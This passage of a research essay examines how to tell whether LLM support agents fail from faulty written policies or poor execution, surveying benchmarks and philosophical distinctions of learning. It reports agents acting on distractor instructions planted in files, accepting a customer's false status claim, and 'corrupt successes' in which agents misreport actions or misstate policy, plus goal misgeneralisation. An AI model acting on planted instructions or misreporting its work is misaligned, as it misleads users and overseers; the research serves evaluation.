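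Random mistakes are easier to handle, and the confidence test in LiSA, the guardrail system by Kim and colleagues, limits their effect. But a tester who misunderstands a clause makes the same mistake every time. Five reports from that tester would be enough for LiSA to adopt the wrong rule, because it does not check whether reports come from independent judgements.

Customers also give feedback, but they have an interest in the result. A customer who was refused a refund has a reason to report the refusal as an error, even if it was correct. Agents are already susceptible to this kind of pressure within a conversation. In Task 5, for example, the regular member falsely claims gold status. Cao found that Mistral Large 3 accepted the claim and offered compensation in two of four attempts, although it could have checked the status in the database.

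In one task that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, a customer wants to cancel a booking and says that the airline has already approved this by phone. In the original key, the agent looks up the booking and stops. In the corrected key, the agent goes on to cancel it, to reflect "the user's prior approval", but Cuadron and colleagues mention no record of the call. An agent trained on the corrected key could learn that a customer's claim of approval is enough to authorise an exception.

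A customer's personality may also have a subtler influence. In the experiments by Borkakoty and colleagues, anxious and outgoing customers got slightly better outcomes than others, and agreeable customers got slightly worse ones, though the correlations were at most about 0.11. Even so, a memory built from such conversations could record a concession to one insistent customer as a rule for everyone.

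Staff can have interests that affect what they report. A team that has to reduce refunds might report generous decisions as failures, and one that answers for customer ratings might report strict ones. Benchmark revisions also come from people with a stake in the scores. Cuadron and colleagues tested their own safeguard on tasks they had revised. According to Barres and colleagues, the fixes in τ³-bench include several from Anthropic, whose models the benchmark ranks. This doesn't show that any particular fix is wrong, and because the fixes are public, anyone can examine the reason for each one.

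A company could get similar protection by separating the report of a failure from the decision to change a rule. The reviewer would identify the suspect clause, quote the feedback, name the person who gave it and draft a correction. The person responsible for the policy would then approve or reject the draft. Until then, the agent would follow the written rule or pass the customer to a human. PolicyBank's plain-English entries would suit this procedure.

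This would add some delay and keep some of the manual work that Choi and colleagues hoped to avoid. But they think finding the faulty clause is harder than editing the text. The agent could still find the clause, and the policy's owner would have to rule on only one sentence at a time.

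## What other tests tell the two kinds of failure apart?

The owner of a policy should only have to rule on failures that a clause caused, so someone must first separate these from the agent's own mistakes. Choi and colleagues would like an automated mechanism to do this. PolicyBank's reviewer makes the distinction implicitly when it decides whether to revise an entry, but Choi and colleagues don't report how accurate these decisions are. They measure only whether the agent passes its tasks, so a reviewer could score well even if it sometimes rewrote a sound entry after the agent made a mistake of its own.

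Other researchers have built tests that bear on the problem, although few of them had wrong rules in mind.

### Supplying the missing rule

The most direct test is to give the agent the information it lacked and see whether it then succeeds. The clarifications for the sister tasks provided this test for faulty rules, and *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) did the same for unwritten rules.

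Twenty simulated users have a total of 284 standing rules, such as avoiding crowded or loud events, which they never volunteer. The agent first helps each user with everyday tasks over about 28 sessions and can ask about preferences during them. Then the user goes offline, and the agent has to make decisions that each depend on one of the rules, such as whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event. A program checks the agent's first relevant decision.

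Eight models passed between 15.0% and 23.7% of these tests by default, and between 82.5% and 96.7% when they were told the relevant rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, went from 20.1% to 96.7%, so the missing rule accounts for 76.6 points of its shortfall and everything else for the remaining 3.3.

Wu and colleagues also measured whether the agents failed to learn the rules or failed to apply them. When a prompt explained that questions about standing rules could help later, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 0.8 such questions per session. Only about 10% of them matched a hidden rule, and the agent learned 13% of the rules. It usually applied the rules it had learned, passing 89% of the tests on them, but its overall score rose only to 32.0%, mainly because it had learned so few.

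The size of the gap depends partly on the design, because Wu and colleagues kept a test only if agents usually passed it with the rule and usually failed it without. The gap therefore doesn't show how often missing rules cause failures in practice. Also, nothing in the prompt contradicts an unstated preference, whereas an agent that learns the right certificate rule still has the wrong one in its prompt.

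τ-Knowledge, a part of τ³-bench, tests whether an agent can find written rules. The agent serves the customers of a fictional bank and has to search 698 documents for the relevant policies and procedures. Barres and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, the best model at the benchmark's release in 2026, solved about 25% of the tasks. With exactly the right documents in hand, it solved 40%. (Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures describe an earlier generation.)

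Finding the documents thus accounted for about 15 points, leaving 60. Barres and colleagues attribute the rest to understanding the documents, drawing the right conclusions and carrying out the actions. This is fair if the documents are correct. If one of them contained a faulty clause, giving it to the agent would not help, and the failure would count towards the 60 points as if it were poor execution. One can detect a wrong rule only by supplying a corrected text.

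Sometimes the agent could have worked out the missing requirement for itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop where payments keep timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries them. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The paper's benchmark, TiGanEval, has 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each task has five requirements, and the user's first instruction covers at most two. The agent can submit up to four times, and after a failed submission a simulated user reports one visible consequence, such as a double charge.

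Eight leading models solved 53 to 67 percentage points fewer tasks with the partial instruction than with a complete one, so they could do much of the work once they knew what it was. Liu and colleagues trace most of the failures to poor use of evidence, even though the failures resemble alignment failures. Some agents repaired the reported case but missed the rule behind it, and others never opened the record that contained the answer.

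When Liu and colleagues told the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, the share of requirements they met was 16 to 34 points higher than when they took it literally. This works because the models can discover every requirement in TiGanEval from the project. An airline's database, by contrast, contains nothing about whether the airline wants to compensate customers who keep a delayed booking.

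### Scoring two abilities separately

If doing a task well and choosing the right instructions are separate abilities, some agents should be good at one and bad at the other. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested this with agents that work through a computer's command line. They took 89 existing tasks and removed a necessary piece of information from the user's request. They put it back as a cue in a file or message that the agent was likely to read, next to an unrelated instruction, the distractor. (They dropped six tasks that an agent could solve without the cue.)

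In one task, the agent has to recover data from a damaged database. The cue describes the damage and gives the expected number of records, while the distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. A good agent uses the cue and ignores the distractor.

Cue use is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it could solve with the full instructions. Distractor resistance is the share of runs in which it saw the distractor and did not act on it. Mavali and colleagues multiply the two to get a score they call task alignment. These are the results for four of their ten agents:

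| Agent | Original tasks solved | Cue use | Distractor resistance | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve nearly the same share of the original tasks but differ by 49 points in task alignment. Mavali and colleagues call the two abilities "only weakly coupled". Across all ten agents, the correlation between the original success rate and task alignment is about 0.34, but excluding Claude Opus 4.7 lowers it to about −0.3.

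They also tried six defences against unwanted instructions. One, which filters what the agent reads, cut the share of distractors that GPT-5.4 mini carried out from 65% to 3%. But it also removed the cues, and the share of tasks solved fell from 36% to 1%. Making an agent distrust instructions in general is therefore a poor remedy, as is making it more lenient in general when its policy is faulty.

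The benchmark doesn't contain wrong rules, though. The user's goal is always right, and the distractor is just unnecessary. In the database task, Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the distractor on the grounds that it did not come from the user. That reasoning wouldn't lead an agent to question the certificate clause, because the clause comes from the operator, whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

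### Checking how the agent reached the result

Some execution failures happen to produce the correct result, so comparing results with the answer key doesn't reveal them. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looks for these failures in the trajectory. Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a flight, saying it was booked this morning. If the agent cancels without checking the booking time, the result is correct only because the customer told the truth.

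Their method reuses the code that ToolGuard generates from the written rules. For every tool call that changes the database, the method determines which facts the relevant rule's code would look up, then searches the earlier conversation for a tool call that returned them. If no earlier call returned those facts but the final database is still correct, the run is a near miss.

Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models four times each on the 50 airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had corrected. Depending on the model, between 8% and 17% of the runs that changed the database were near misses. GPT-5 Chat had the highest rate, with 17 near misses in 98 such runs. The most common failure was moving a customer onto a flight without first checking its status.

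The measured rate of near misses depends heavily on the detector. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels perfectly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but with so many false alarms that the measured rate would have been 17% to 20%.

A near miss is not always an execution failure under the formal definition by Choi and colleagues. The flight really was booked that morning, so the policy permits the cancellation. The agent has violated the policy only if the policy requires the lookup itself.

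Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, apply a broader standard. They examined GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 on τ-bench, with four attempts per task, and used GPT-5 to judge the conversations. They call a success corrupt if the final result is correct but the agent did at least one of the following:

- broke the policy
- misstated the policy to the customer
- misreported data
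- said it had done something it had not done, or the reverse
- disregarded the customer's wishes
- left a question unanswered

Here are the success rates before and after removing the corrupt successes:

| Model | Retail, before | Retail, after | Airline, before | Airline, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

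Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. Mistral scored higher than Kimi in retail before the correction and lower afterwards. No model completed more than 24% of tasks properly in all four attempts.

Many of the "corrupt" runs were less serious than the word suggests. In the airline domain, only 24% to 35% of the faults were actions that broke the policy, and many of the others concerned what the agent told the customer. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They checked only cases the judge had flagged, so we don't know how many it missed. The judge, GPT-5, also rated its own conversations, and it came out best.

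Both studies take the written policy as the standard, so they find hidden execution failures but not faulty rules. If an agent sends Noah Muller his $50 although he keeps his booking, this is a success under the original answer key but a corrupt success under a strict judge. If several models have corrupt successes that involve the same clause, the clause or the answer key may be wrong. A skipped lookup in only one model is more likely to be an execution failure.

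### Can anyone reliably judge compliance?

These methods need a reliable way to tell whether an agent followed the policy. Im compared four automatic evaluators with human judgements:

- the benchmark's own scoring with the answer key
- a language model that reads the conversation
- the same model with the policy document in its prompt
- a simple program that compares whether the agent should have changed the database with whether it did

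Two annotators labelled 120 of the study's 2,160 conversations for policy compliance and for whether the agent had handled the task correctly. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with them, weighted to represent all the conversations:

| Evaluator | Policy compliance | Task correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 65.3% | 81.8% |
| Language model | 67.2% | 58.4% |
| Language model with policy | 67.1% | 62.2% |
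| Simple program | 59.5% | 76.6% |
| Always answering "yes" | 68.8% | 56.8% |

On policy compliance, none of the evaluators agreed with the annotators more often than a rule that calls every conversation compliant. The annotators considered about 69% of the conversations compliant, so the rule scores about 69% without finding any violations. The differences on compliance are small enough to be chance, so the result doesn't prove that the evaluators are useless, but their verdicts are a poor basis for sorting failures.

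More specific errors support this conclusion. In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change it should not have made, and the language model passed all 11, with or without the policy. The policy made GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, a stricter judge but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones. Without the policy, it passed six of the 11. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered right in every respect.

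The two human annotators also found compliance hard to judge. After meeting to align their criteria, they still agreed on only 74% of the conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They had decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, so an agent that skipped a lookup but happened to reach the right state would count as compliant. Rabinovich and colleagues would call that conversation a near miss.

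### Tracing a single failure to its cause

A failed run usually has several plausible explanations. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests an explanation by building new tasks that keep the suspected cause and change everything else. For example, if an agent adds up some figures but stops before saving the report, a new task might ask it to query a database and deliver the results in a file. If there are at least three new tasks and the agent makes the same error in at least two thirds of them, the system treats the error as a general behaviour of the agent.

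Huang and colleagues ran the system on 22 combinations of models and agent software. Of 239 proposed explanations, they tested 119 for recurrence, 94 of them on three or more new tasks. For 20 of those 94, the error recurred in enough tasks to meet the criterion. For 26 it recurred in too few tasks, and for 48 it did not recur. An explanation that fits one trajectory is therefore weak evidence about what the agent will do on another task.

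A failure to recur doesn't refute an explanation, however. The system makes three attempts at each new task. An error with a 10% chance of occurring in each attempt would be absent from all nine attempts at three tasks with a probability of

0.9⁹ ≈ 39%.

The method would also misclassify failures caused by a wrong rule. If the new tasks kept the certificate clause, an obedient agent would withhold the certificate in all of them, and the system would attribute the failures to the agent's behaviour. A more informative test would keep the same customer and correct the clause. If the agent issues the certificate under the corrected clause but refuses under the original, it is following its instructions and the original clause caused the refusal.

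ProbeAgent is designed to remove such cases before the agent attempts them. A reviewing model checks each task for mismatches between its instructions and the program that grades the result. Over 1,451 rounds of task building, it found 220 in which the instructions omitted a necessary rule and 255 in which the grading program enforced a requirement that the instructions didn't mention. Both resemble policy gaps, but Huang and colleagues treat them as defects in the test, which is reasonable if the aim is to study the agent.

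Lists of failure types have the same problem. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into ten categories, such as ignoring instructions, repeating steps and stopping too early. None of the categories is for wrong rules. The closest is "wrong context", which includes relying on misleading information, but the paper classes it as a failure of the agent's reasoning. None of the ten categories fits GPT-5's refusal to compensate Muller.

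Their test data wouldn't reveal the omission. They created failures with known causes by inserting errors into the agent's behaviour in successful runs, so the rules were never at fault. Even so, GPT-5.1 on its own correctly identified only 18% of the causes. Their own system, which first converts the trajectory into a structured graph, identified 28% to 54%, depending on the setup.

*VerificAgent* (2025) comes closer to including a wrong rule. It divides the failures of computer-using agents into missing knowledge in the agent's memory, bad plans, and bad execution of good plans. For one model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, missing knowledge caused 32% of the failures. After a review corrected the memory, this share was zero by definition, so any failure caused by a mistake the review introduced would have to go into one of the other two categories.

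The reported percentages and margins of error imply about 56 failures before the correction and 50 afterwards. If both sets come from the same tasks, 18 failures from missing knowledge disappeared but the total fell by only six. Many of those tasks probably had a second problem that a single label per failure couldn't record and that became visible once the agent had the right knowledge.

### How to diagnose a failed run

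No one of these tests separates a wrong rule from poor execution, but a developer can combine them:

1. **Check the test.** Look for tool errors, missing data and a simulated customer who departed from the script.
2. **Compare the trajectory with the written rules.** Include the lookups that the rules depend on. If the agent broke a clear rule, there was an execution failure. If its decision varies between attempts, check whether the clause has more than one reading.
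3. **Ask the policy's owner.** If the agent obeyed the rules and still failed, quote the clause it relied on and ask what should have happened. Don't reveal the answer key, which could influence the reply. If the owner agrees with the agent, the key is wrong.
4. **Change only the rule.** If the owner wants a different result, repeat the case several times with the corrected clause and several times with an equally prominent reminder of the old one. If only the correction helps, the old clause was the cause.
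5. **Test the limits of the correction.** Try one new customer who should benefit and one who should not.
6. **Practise what remains.** Any failures that persist under the right rule are execution failures.

Step 4 is worth doing even after an execution failure, because the same run can have both problems. A wrong diagnosis has different costs depending on the real cause:

| Real cause | Diagnosis | Consequence |
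|---|---|---|
| Poor execution | Wrong rule | The agent replaces a sound rule and treats later customers wrongly |
| Wrong rule | Poor execution | The agent practises the rule and refuses eligible customers more reliably |
| Wrong answer key | Wrong rule | The agent adopts a rule that the organisation doesn't want |
| Wrong answer key | Poor execution | The agent learns to break a sound rule |

When the cause is uncertain, the choice depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the clause is wrong, K the loss from keeping a wrong clause, and C the loss from changing a sound one. Changing the clause is the better guess only if pK > (1 − p)C, or

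p > C / (C + K).

Suppose 100 eligible customers a week complain about a delay and keep their bookings. If the airline doesn't want to pay them, changing the clause costs $5,000 a week. If it does, suppose each refusal costs $20 in lost goodwill, or $2,000 a week. The agent should then change the clause only if the probability that the clause is wrong exceeds 5,000/7,000, or about 71%. At exactly that probability, either guess loses an average of about $1,430 a week, so asking the policy's owner is much cheaper.

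## How sharp is the line between the two kinds of learning?

A developer who sorts failures by cause assumes that practising a rule and correcting it are different activities. A philosopher, an organisation theorist, a computer scientist and two psychologists have made similar distinctions, though each differs slightly from the others. Two recent experiments don't fit neatly on either side. In one, agents correct written documentation by trial and error, and in the other, models learn written rules by practice.

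### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim. The poor player can recite them all and still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to follow it. Another maxim about how to apply the others would not help, since he would have to apply that one too. Ryle concludes that "we can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods". By discipline he means exercises with examples and criticism.

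A policy gap looks like a missing fact, since the hand-written clarifications removed most of Gemini 3 Pro's failures on the airline sister tasks. But written instructions also help with skills. In SkillLearnBench, the agent solved far more tasks when given skill documents written by people. Ryle would call such documents manuals for novices. They help a language model so much because it can already follow written instructions.

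The comparison also breaks down over what a rule is. Ryle treats rules as imperatives rather than truths, since nobody can affirm or deny a recipe. The certificate clause isn't true or false either, but the statement that the airline wants certain customers to have a certificate can be. An agent that resolves the gap learns this fact, and then needs the know-how to act on it. Ryle uses the term "museum-possession" for the knowledge of someone who can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but can't use it to work out any other distance. PolicyBank's agent would possess a corrected entry in the same way if it never retrieved it.

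Finding the fault in a policy also takes know-how. Ryle argued that a scientist must know how to investigate before discovering any particular fact. Similarly, a reviewer might get better at spotting false dependencies by practising on many faulty policies, so resolving policy gaps can itself be a skill.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's distinction comes closer, because it concerns rules from the start. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) explains it with a thermostat. A thermostat that turns the heat on or off to keep a room at 68°F is doing single-loop learning, because it corrects errors without questioning the setting. If it could also question the setting, it would be doing double-loop learning. In an organisation, single-loop learning keeps action "within stated policy guidelines", while double-loop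 learning questions the policies and objectives. An agent that learns to collect all the items before an exchange is doing single-loop learning, and a reviewer that rewrites the certificate rule is doing double-loop learning.

In *Organizational Learning II*, a later book, Argyris and Schön warn that whether learning is good depends on the values that define "improvement". The warning applies to practice under a bad rule. An agent that practises the certificate clause does improve by the standard of the text. Argyris mentions that air traffic controllers can in effect go on strike by following their procedures to the letter. Unlike the agent, they do this on purpose, but in both cases obeying the rules produces a bad result for the organisation.

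Whether learning counts as double-loop, though, depends on which goal it is judged against. PolicyBank's reviewer takes the developer's feedback as its target and adjusts the entries until the results match. It questions the written policy but not the developer's wishes, so relative to those wishes its learning is single-loop. Double-loop learning at that level would involve asking whether the airline should pay for delays at all.

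Another obstacle for Argyris is that people conceal errors that could get someone into trouble. The top managers of a large newspaper were locked in rivalry and believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix it. A year after they introduced both, some errors had disappeared, but the new system concealed the more difficult ones. Unlike a language-model reviewer, the staff who give it feedback have careers to protect.

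### New knowledge or better use of the old

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich asked whether a learning program knows more afterwards or only makes better use of what it knew. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, builds on Allen Newell's idea of describing a program by the knowledge and goals that would make its behaviour rational. This description ignores computing time, so a program counts as knowing everything that follows from the facts it has. It leads to three classes of learning:

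- **Symbol-level learning** improves performance without adding knowledge. The program LEX practised integrals and learned which technique to try first. With unlimited time, it could have solved the same integrals before.
- **Deductive knowledge-level learning** adds facts from outside and draws their consequences. The database program MRS has the rule that all men are mortal. When a user enters that Homer is a man, it can answer that Homer is mortal.
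- **Nondeductive knowledge-level learning** goes beyond the evidence. The program AQ11 derived general rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants.

Practising a clear policy is symbol-level learning, because the policy already implies the right action. But an agent that discovers how the airport menu on a website behaves learns new facts, so some skill acquisition is knowledge-level learning. Policy-gap resolution also takes two forms. A reviewer that receives an explanation of the right rule is like MRS, while one that learns only of a failure has to generalise, as AQ11 did. The "deductive" label that Choi and colleagues use fits only the case with an explanation.

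In an exception that helps their case, Dietterich accepts that elimination is deductive if the learner knows the right rule is on a finite list and strikes out candidates until one remains. The 72 possible repairs to the airline policy would qualify, provided exactly one of them is right. He considers this a very special case, since most of the interesting learning problems have infinitely many candidates.

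His 1986 definition also, oddly, excludes some corrections, because it says a program learns at the knowledge level only if it can afterwards answer a question it could not answer before. Under a strict reading of the certificate clause, the answer for Noah Muller was already no. A correction that only changes that answer to yes would not count as knowledge-level learning. In a companion chapter, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich requires only that the program's knowledge change, and the correction meets that condition.

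The classification also depends on what we count as the system. A chess grandmaster who knows the rules already "knows" perfect play in Newell's sense, so years of study would add no knowledge. Dietterich finds this unsatisfying and treats the grandmaster's store of board patterns as a separate system, which does gain knowledge. Similarly, PolicyBank gains knowledge when a developer explains the right rule, but PolicyBank and the developer together may know no more than before.

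### Slips and mistakes

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason, who studied human error, distinguish slips from mistakes. A slip is an action that departs from a sound intention, and a mistake is a faulty intention or plan, however well the person carries it out. Execution failures seem to be slips, and alignment failures seem to be mistakes.

The match is only partial. In one attempt at Muller's task, Mistral Large 3 applied the rate for cancelled flights to a delayed one. Norman and Reason would call this a mistake, because the model carried out its plan but the plan was wrong. Choi and colleagues would call it an execution failure, because the written rules forbid the payment. In *Human Error* (1990), Reason makes a finer distinction between misapplying a good rule and applying a bad one, which is closer to the distinction between the two failure types.

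Even then, the psychologists are describing errors within one person. If the certificate clause is wrong, the error is its author's, who may have slipped while typing or misunderstood what the airline wanted. The agent that follows the clause has done neither.

### Correcting documentation by trial and error

Sometimes an agent has to practise in order to correct a text. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, gave agents tools with missing or uninformative documentation and tested whether they could find out what the tools did. The benchmark has three environments:

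- **Function calls:** The agent has a simple task, such as looking up the weather, and two to four tools. The researchers replaced the tools' names with labels like "function_1" and removed some or all of the documentation.
- **Chess:** At each turn, the agent picks one of several chess programs, which then chooses the move. In one version, each program plays well in one phase of the game and at random in the others. In another version, the programs differ only in strength.
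- **Search:** The agent answers difficult questions using nine search tools that cover different kinds of documents. One version adds a tool that searches everything.

Their own method, ToolObserver, has the agent attempt tasks with the current documentation. An editor model then reads the trajectories and rewrites the documentation, and the cycle repeats. For chess and search, the system learned from separate training tasks, and the editor saw the correct answers or a score. For function calls, it had only the tools' outputs and error messages to go on. These are GPT-5's results in percent:

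| Measure | Poor documentation | Learned documentation | True documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls completed (descriptions but no parameters) | 0 | 86 | 95 |
| Best chess program chosen, by phase | 23.5 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Best chess program chosen, by strength | 24.9 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Questions answered with nine search tools | 18.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Questions answered with full search as well | 21.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

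Even when the descriptions were also missing, the agent completed 80% of the function calls. Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tries out each tool separately before the task, completed 44% and used 7.5 times as many tokens for exploration. Function calls are the easiest case for trial and error because a wrong argument usually produces an error at once, while the effects of choosing a poor chess program may not show until several moves later.

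Some of the learned chess documentation was false. The opening program plays strongly while at least 26 pieces besides the kings are on the board, and randomly after that. The learned description recommends it for "simplified positions, especially endgames", where its moves are random. The agent's choices still improved overall, so a higher score does not show that every correction was right.

This learning looks like skill acquisition, with repeated attempts and a score, but it produces a corrected text, and that text is of a different kind from the text in policy-gap resolution. Running a tool can expose errors in its documentation, which describes what the tool does, but not in a policy, which prescribes what the agent should do. The certificate tool, for example, will send Muller $50 whether or not the airline wants him to have it.

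### Training a policy into the weights

Practice can also teach rules. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, trained policies into models' weights so that a short identifier could replace the document in the prompt. They wanted to save computation, since the policy makes up about 35% of the input in τ-bench and can reach about 50,000 tokens in real businesses.

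The baseline fine-tuned a model on 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples with the correct reasoning and tool calls. The proposed method, category-aware policy continued pretraining, adds a stage before this fine-tuning. A language model sorts the policy into facts, rules of behaviour, and simple or complex conditions. It then writes training text: paraphrases and questions for every category, demonstrations for rules of behaviour, and simulated cases for conditions.

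The researchers generated artificial policies to control the difficulty. The table shows the share of tasks completed under the hardest policies in their main comparison, which had three levels of nested if–else rules:

| Model | Policy in prompt, no training | Training method | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | Fine-tuning only | 0% | 14% | 52% |
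| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | With continued pretraining | 36% | 63% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | Fine-tuning only | 1% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | With continued pretraining | 16% | 27% | 47% |

The extra stage helped at every size, and most when examples were scarce. Through training, Qwen2.5 learned rules that it could hardly follow when they were in the prompt. Qwen3, which reasons better, did worse after training on 30,000 examples than with the policy in its prompt.

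For τ-bench's retail tasks, Liu and colleagues had only 282 worked examples, which Qwen3 had produced itself. Qwen3 completed 27.0% of the tasks with the policy in its prompt, 23.5% after fine-tuning alone and 28.7% with the full method, which also shortened the input by 35%. The original retail set has 115 tasks, so these figures correspond to 31, 27 and 33 tasks, and the full method's gain over the prompt is two tasks in a single run.

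The rules learned in training were hard to change through the prompt. Qwen3 with the full method completed only 9% to 25% of the tasks when the prompt overrode some of the rules, and 5% to 8% when it replaced the whole policy. Argyris similarly says that people stop being aware of the programs behind their skills, generalise them "ruthlessly" and find them hard to alter.

As the number of worked examples grew from 1,000 to 30,000, Qwen3's success rate rose from 16% to 47%, but its score for answering questions about the policy fell from 59 to 13 out of 100. This is much as Ryle would expect, since he distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing facts about it.

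None of this resolves a policy gap, because the training takes the policy as given. If the document contained a faulty clause, the training would also make a later correction in the prompt less likely to work.

### A procedure or a norm?

One could defend the distinction by saying that the two kinds of learning differ in what the agent learns (a procedure or a norm), not in how it learns. The experiments support the claim that the two don't differ in method. Trial and error improved documentation, worked examples taught norms, and explanations help with mathematics as well as with faulty policies. The swings in PolicyBank's insurance entry also look more like trial and error than deduction.

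The claim about content needs revising. Liu and colleagues trained models that learned norms without closing any policy gap, and the agents Hallinan and colleagues tested corrected texts that are neither procedures nor norms. A single sentence can also be both, as with the instruction to collect all the items before an exchange, which is a procedure and one of the shop's written rules.

The distinction is easier to defend if it depends on what the learner keeps fixed. In skill acquisition, the written rules stay fixed and the agent's behaviour changes. In policy-gap resolution, the organisation's requirement stays fixed and the rules, or at least the agent's interpretation of them, change. The same lesson can therefore be either kind. Suppose the airline does want to compensate customers who keep their bookings. An agent that learns to pay them while the old clause is still in force has resolved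 a gap. Once the airline rewrites the clause, learning to pay them is skill acquisition, because the agent is only learning to follow the rules.

Defined this way, the line is sharp wherever there is a clear text and a clear requirement, and it blurs where either is uncertain. It also indicates what kind of evidence a developer needs:

| What is wrong | Example | What can expose the error |
|---|---|---|
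| Behaviour | The agent exchanges one item before asking about the others | A comparison with the written rules |
| Description | The documentation recommends the opening program for endgames | Running the program |
| Norm | The clause denies a certificate that the airline wants to give | A decision by the policy's owner |

### "Alignment" in AI safety

In AI safety, alignment usually concerns the goals that an AI system itself pursues. One way it can fail is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was right, but the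 agent had learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training.

An alignment failure, as Choi and colleagues use the term, is the opposite case, in which the agent faithfully follows a wrong instruction. The most similar problem in AI safety is a misspecified objective, where designers ask for or reward something other than what they want. A single conversation may not show which problem an agent has, because an agent that had learned to refuse customers in general would also withhold Muller's $50. Repeating the conversation with a corrected clause would distinguish the two problems.
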